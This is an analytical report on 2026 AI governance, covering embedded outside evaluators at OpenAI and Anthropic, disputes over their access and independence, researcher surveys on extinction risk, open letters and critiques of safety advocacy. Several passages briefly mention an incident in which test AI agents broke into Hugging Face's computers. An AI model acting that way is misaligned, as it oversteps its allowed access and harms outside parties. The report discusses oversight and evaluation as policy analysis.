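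Few people think OpenAI's terms give its assessors employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

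Apollo Research also cannot publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish employees' accounts, the kind of evidence that most often exposes wrongdoing in other industries.

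Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, described Altman's promise of employee-like access as an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

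Funding for outside evaluators varies. METR works unpaid, while Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has discussed pilots that non-profits would fund themselves. Accenture is also a business partner of Anthropic, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators would need a viable business model. The 2020 report had left much the same funding question to a task force.

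### The first results

As of early December, no evaluator is known to have published findings under the new arrangements. Transluce's six weeks had not ended, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, comes closest to a result. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw test scores for unreleased models and data on staff and computing power, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed most of the current acceleration to help from AI.

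The figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent real research.

Readers cannot check the conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted this criticism in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. The first reason is ordinary trade secrecy, and the second is Bostrom's old worry about a close race. Both require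 the same redactions here, so the redactions do not show which reason mattered more.

The arrangement resembles the selective sharing that the 2018 report on malicious use suggested. Information too sensitive to publish goes to a few trusted people, who tell everyone else what it means. Evaluators can then examine a company without helping its rivals, but the public depends on the judgement of perhaps a dozen of them.

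### Access and independence

A company that chooses its own evaluators can stop inviting the critical ones. Evaluators who know this may soften their findings to keep their access, even if nobody asks them to. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and companies have an incentive to interpret "confidential" broadly.

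In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI doing its own research, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and badly framed questions. Anthropic did not end the relationship, and five months later METR had desks in Anthropic's offices.

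METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These reviews show that an evaluator can criticise a company without losing access, at least when the company has publicly committed to outside review. They leave open what would happen if an evaluator's findings threatened the release of a valuable product. Losing Anthropic's goodwill would also have hurt METR less than it would hurt a firm that depends on fees.

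Evaluators have tried to protect themselves by being open about their limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. Apollo may explain which questions it could not assess and how redactions affected its conclusions. METR has similar rights at Anthropic, and also wants private interviews with staff and timely publication. Such openness is a good defence against redactions, which the evaluator can see, but it helps less when the evaluator never learns that evidence exists. A company that controls who is interviewed can withhold a good deal of evidence without redacting anything.

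More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking that auditors have full independence, broad access to models, and protection from retaliation by AI companies. Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar protection, a safe harbour, in 2024. Laws could help by giving auditors a right of access, as Illinois's will from 2028, so that companies could not shut them out for being critical.

The tests would still be unreliable if independent evaluators ran them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize from a model's test results to other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as they move from single models to groups of agents, the kind of system involved in the Hugging Face attack.

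### Advocacy, accident or both

Outside assessment had begun before July 2026 and before the attack on Hugging Face. METR's first published review of an Anthropic risk report dates from October 2025. The next month OpenAI endorsed independent assessments in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), and in May 2026 it offered evaluators advice in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). METR and Anthropic also started work on the acceleration study well before Amodei's essay.

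But the companies kept most of the control. Six years after the 2020 report, outsiders mostly tested the models or reviewed the documents that a company chose to show them. About two months after the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and by the end of September six companies had accepted the general idea of an external auditor. CNBC wrote that evaluators had been in a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry only two months earlier. The timing suggests that the accidents caused most of this shift, since advocacy alone had not achieved it and the academic argument had not changed since January.

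Accidents alone cannot as easily explain why the companies chose to let outsiders study training records, interview staff and publish what they found. When test agents break into another company's computers, the obvious response is stronger containment, which OpenAI did put in place. The attack did not require the companies to give outsiders this access, and they could have hired ordinary security consultants or asked for government inspectors instead.

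The companies' response suggests that the advocates had supplied a ready-made remedy. The companies' promises of deep access and freedom to publish closely follow the literature on auditing, and they turned to people who already knew how to carry out such proposals. METR was available to investigate within weeks because it had been testing models since before GPT-4's release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, co-wrote Casper's paper on the limits of black-box access.

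Accenture fits this explanation less well. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator before announcing METR's new role, and a large consultancy would have been a natural choice even if no academic had written about AI audits. Bank supervision, which developed independently of research on catastrophic risk, also provided a model. The companies had other reasons to welcome private evaluators. Both were considering large stock-market listings, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, and an outside evaluator may be easier to deal with than a regulator. These pressures help explain why the companies accepted scrutiny, but not why they chose METR and Apollo, which had spent years studying deception and loss of control.

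The combined explanation, that advocacy shaped the remedy and the accidents made it acceptable, therefore fits best. Credit for the advocacy belongs mainly to METR, Apollo Research and the researchers around Brundage. CSER staff helped write the 2020 report, but the centre is not known to have been directly involved in the 2026 arrangements.

A norm seems to be forming that AI companies should justify limits on outside evaluators' access. When OpenAI gave its assessors less than Altman had promised, evaluators, journalists and its own former staff demanded a justification, and the company answered that standards did not yet exist. A year earlier, hardly anyone would have expected it to justify denying outsiders access to its Slack.

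## What AI researchers accept, and the dispute over the advocates' influence

Most of the people who wanted OpenAI to justify its terms in 2026 worked on AI safety or wrote about it, but a norm has to be shared beyond that group. CSER's 2021 claim was about the whole AI community, and several surveys since 2019 have collected the views of that community's members.

### Review before publication and open models

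In September and October 2019, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a team led by the political scientist Baobao Zhang surveyed machine-learning researchers about the governance of AI. The team was close to the advocates, since it included Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports other questions from the same survey, says the team contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML and a panel of earlier respondents. Fewer than one in five of those invited replied, 524 in all.

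A strong majority of the researchers surveyed thought that institutions doing machine-learning research should review it for possible harms before publishing. This is the best direct evidence that ordinary researchers accepted an idea raised as a question in the 2018 report on malicious use. But nobody is known to have asked researchers about this before GPT-2, so we can't tell from the survey whether opinion had changed. Researchers can also support such reviews without agreeing to withhold any work.

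No later survey is known to have repeated the question, so there is no trend to report on the publication norm. When Noemi Dreksler, another member of the team, surveyed AI researchers again, she asked whether AI systems could have experiences of their own (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger survey from University College London (UCL). Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, though they each decided for themselves what "open source" meant. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' effects.

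Researchers can hold these views and still support review, because looking for harms does not rule out publishing. AI conferences eventually took roughly this approach. Seger and colleagues' proposal to keep the most capable models' weights private goes much further, and there is no sign that most researchers accept it. Nearly all the specialists surveyed in 2023 wanted dangerous-capability tests and outside audits, but they were a much narrower group than AI researchers as a whole.

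### Two answers about extinction

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks respondents how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The UCL team instead asked an open question and sorted the answers into categories by hand, and its results look irreconcilable with those of AI Impacts.

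| Survey | Researchers analysed | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%; between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | The same | Median 10%; 51% gave at least 10% |
| UCL, June to July 2024 | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered this question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |

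Most of the difference between the AI Impacts and UCL results comes from the questions. A researcher might think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity, but be certain that it is already spreading fake news. She would count towards the 51 per cent in the AI Impacts survey, and might well answer "misinformation" in UCL's. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest AI Impacts round, makes the same point. The results of that round support it too, since 83 per cent of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

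No worry was common in the UCL survey, including existential risk at 3 per cent. Malicious use, the largest category, had only 10.6 per cent. Alignment and control had 4 per cent, and advanced AI, safety in general and human disempowerment each had less. These last four categories and existential risk add up to 12 per cent, but the share of respondents may be lower because one answer could count in up to three categories. The advocates had publicised the most common worry, malicious use, in the 2018 report on that subject, although hardly any respondents who mentioned misuse described a specific case.

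The samples differ as well. UCL invited 99,516 authors of AI-related preprints, including social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields, while AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at leading technical venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that this selection left out the main venues for AI and ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had done.

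Both surveys had low response rates. AI Impacts received replies from about 10 per cent of the 19,874 addresses it wrote to in December 2024. UCL reports a rate of 7.6 per cent, but that includes everyone who started the survey, and only about 5 per cent finished it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 AI Impacts round, found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This eases concern about bias by age or country, for example, but does not show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply than unworried ones of the same age in the same country.

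O'Donovan and colleagues' deeper objection to the AI Impacts surveys is that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts' own results give this some support. In December 2024 respondents put a 50 per cent chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two events are nearly the same, so an answer that moves by 56 years with the wording is a poor forecast. The surveys can still show that many researchers do not regard the danger as negligible.

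Neither team is neutral. O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI Impacts as focused on existential risk. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges help from several of the advocates, including Jaan Tallinn and Shahar Avin. The UCL team urges policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so its survey rounds can be compared over time. The predicted date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment rose from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but this exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2023 the share giving at least 10 per cent was already close to half on some wordings,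 so only a few more people had to choose 10 for the median to double.

Greater worry has not produced agreement about what to do. In December 2024, respondents were asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic; 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current speed. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 per cent in a year. The survey took place well before the accidents of 2026. The only researcher poll known since then, by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, found nearly 40 per cent in favour of slowing the most advanced systems (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). It asked a different question and had 103 respondents, which would give a margin of error of about nine points even for a random sample.

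### Three open letters

An open letter is weaker evidence of opinion than a survey, because nobody counts the people who declined to sign. But it can put pressure on those in charge, and advocates have used three prominent letters to do so.

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer is known to have done so. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligent systems. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters. The 2023 letter failed because every developer would have had to stop at once, and voter support does not solve that problem. In CNA's *Why AI leaders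 are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said a simultaneous stop might be harder to arrange than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no specific demands, which made it easy for company heads to sign while their companies went on as before.

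The statement probably changed what respectable people could say. It may have helped bring about the Bletchley Park declaration less than six months later, though it was only one of several pressures on ministers. Outside the field, 70 per cent of American voters in a July 2023 poll agreed with the statement, but only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did the following year, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

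*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, came mainly from inside the industry. Its more than 1,250 signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" and that the tools for slowing the whole frontier did not yet exist. They were asking for those tools and left open when to use them. Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data* quotes this passage but describes the statement as a plea to the US government to slow AI down, which is a stronger request than the passage makes.

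Much more followed this letter than the first one. Dario Amodei's September essay was called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and by December OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing in public about how to measure the limits a slowdown would need. The shared phrase suggests that the letter influenced at least how the companies described the problem. It had advantages over the 2023 letter, because a company can ignore a university centre more easily than the engineers it depends on. Google had found this in 2018, when over 3,000 employees signed a petition against its work on a military computer-vision project. But the attack on Hugging Face happened in the same month as the letter, and a researcher's widely noticed resignation from Anthropic came shortly before Amodei's essay, so the letter's effect cannot be separated from the effects of these events.

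### Whether the advocates crowded out other harms

The sharpest criticism of the advocates is that a small network with shared funders persuaded the world to worry about the wrong things. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a group of related ideologies with roots in eugenics. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while developers use the language of safety to avoid accountability. O'Donovan and colleagues write that the AI safety field has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate and unequally distributed ones, citing a 2024 study of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and others.

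Part of the dispute is about the advocates' motives. There is good evidence that they form a network. A few philanthropists paid for much of the work, and the same people appear on reports, company staff lists and government panels. But this mostly shows that the advocates share beliefs and funders, and it does not show that they are insincere. Whether the danger is real or a given safeguard works also does not depend on where the idea came from.

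Contrary to the claim about the advocates' effect, attention to catastrophe does not seem to have reduced researchers' attention to other problems. Both large surveys found more concern about misinformation than about AI escaping control. In their 2020 NeurIPS impact statements, researchers wrote far more about bias and privacy than about disaster. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review of mainly peer-reviewed work, found a great deal of research on practical problems with existing systems, such as how to make them harder to fool. However, much of the advocates' own writing appears in reports and on forums, so a review of peer-reviewed papers will tend to undercount it.

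The critics have a better case on public debate and on law. In an appeal at the end of its survey, the UCL team wrote that the range of researchers' views was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025). In the autumn of 2026, for example, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading laboratories, several of whom spoke of human extinction. Palisade says they are not a representative sample, since it found them through its own contacts and many had worked on safety teams (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*).

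The duties that California, New York and Illinois place on the largest developers almost exclusively concern catastrophic risk. The four risks that every signatory of the European code must assess also exclude bias and job losses. But legislators might not have written these duties around discrimination even without the focus on catastrophic risk. They have passed other laws on employment and privacy, and nobody has shown that this focus weakened those laws. There is also no good estimate of how much of the philanthropic money for catastrophic risk would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

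Who works in the field may affect its priorities as much as who funds it. In UCL's survey, 8 per cent of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4 per cent of men. Men made up 81 per cent of that sample and 91 per cent of the 2019 sample. A field with more women might have set different priorities, whatever the philanthropists wanted.

Some critics reject the premise that extinction is a scientific question. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, added that making a working virus depends on getting the order, temperature and surroundings of every step right, and that most attempts would fail. These objections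 are strong against confident predictions of doom but weaker against the practices the advocates asked for, because a test of whether a model can break into a company network gives a definite result that even people who expect no apocalypse may want to know.

### Whether restriction serves the largest companies

Opponents of restriction also argue that it protects the leading companies. This worry is common among researchers. Most of UCL's respondents thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and slightly more named concentration of power than existential risk as their main worry.

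Some evidence about the companies' motives supports the critics. OpenAI's chief scientist said competition was a bigger reason than safety for withholding details of GPT-4's training, and Anthropic's warnings about open-weight models favor its own business of selling access to closed ones. These cases are weak evidence about the academics' motives, since academics gain nothing directly from a company's market share, though some later took jobs at the companies.

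The evidence on effects is mixed. Closed models have reduced outside scientists' access and made results harder to reproduce. But restriction has not kept competitors out, since open models trail closed ones by only about four to eight months. The American state laws exempt smaller companies from most of their duties, so for now they burden the largest developers more than their small rivals. A licensing system for highly capable models, which Seger and colleagues suggested, could burden small companies more, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers. No government has tried such a system for open weights, so this remains a prediction.

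### Academic authority and company decisions

Academics may also make a company's choices look more principled than they are. In its case study, for example, CSER described OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 as following an academic recommendation. This gave scholarly approval to a decision that OpenAI had largely reached by itself, and the university stood to gain from the claim.

In nearly a quarter of the answers to UCL's open question, respondents blamed malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use of AI. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this fits the view of technology enthusiasts who would regulate AI's users but not its developers. The phrase "malicious use" can encourage that view because it attributes the wrongdoing to the user. In their proposals, however, the advocates mostly ask developers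 to test, restrict and report.

Nobody has measured how much, if at all, academic approval increases the trust that the public or politicians place in a company. Approval from outsiders also carries a risk for the company. METR's involvement lends credibility to Anthropic's risk reports, but METR's credibility also made its criticism of one of them in May 2026 more embarrassing.
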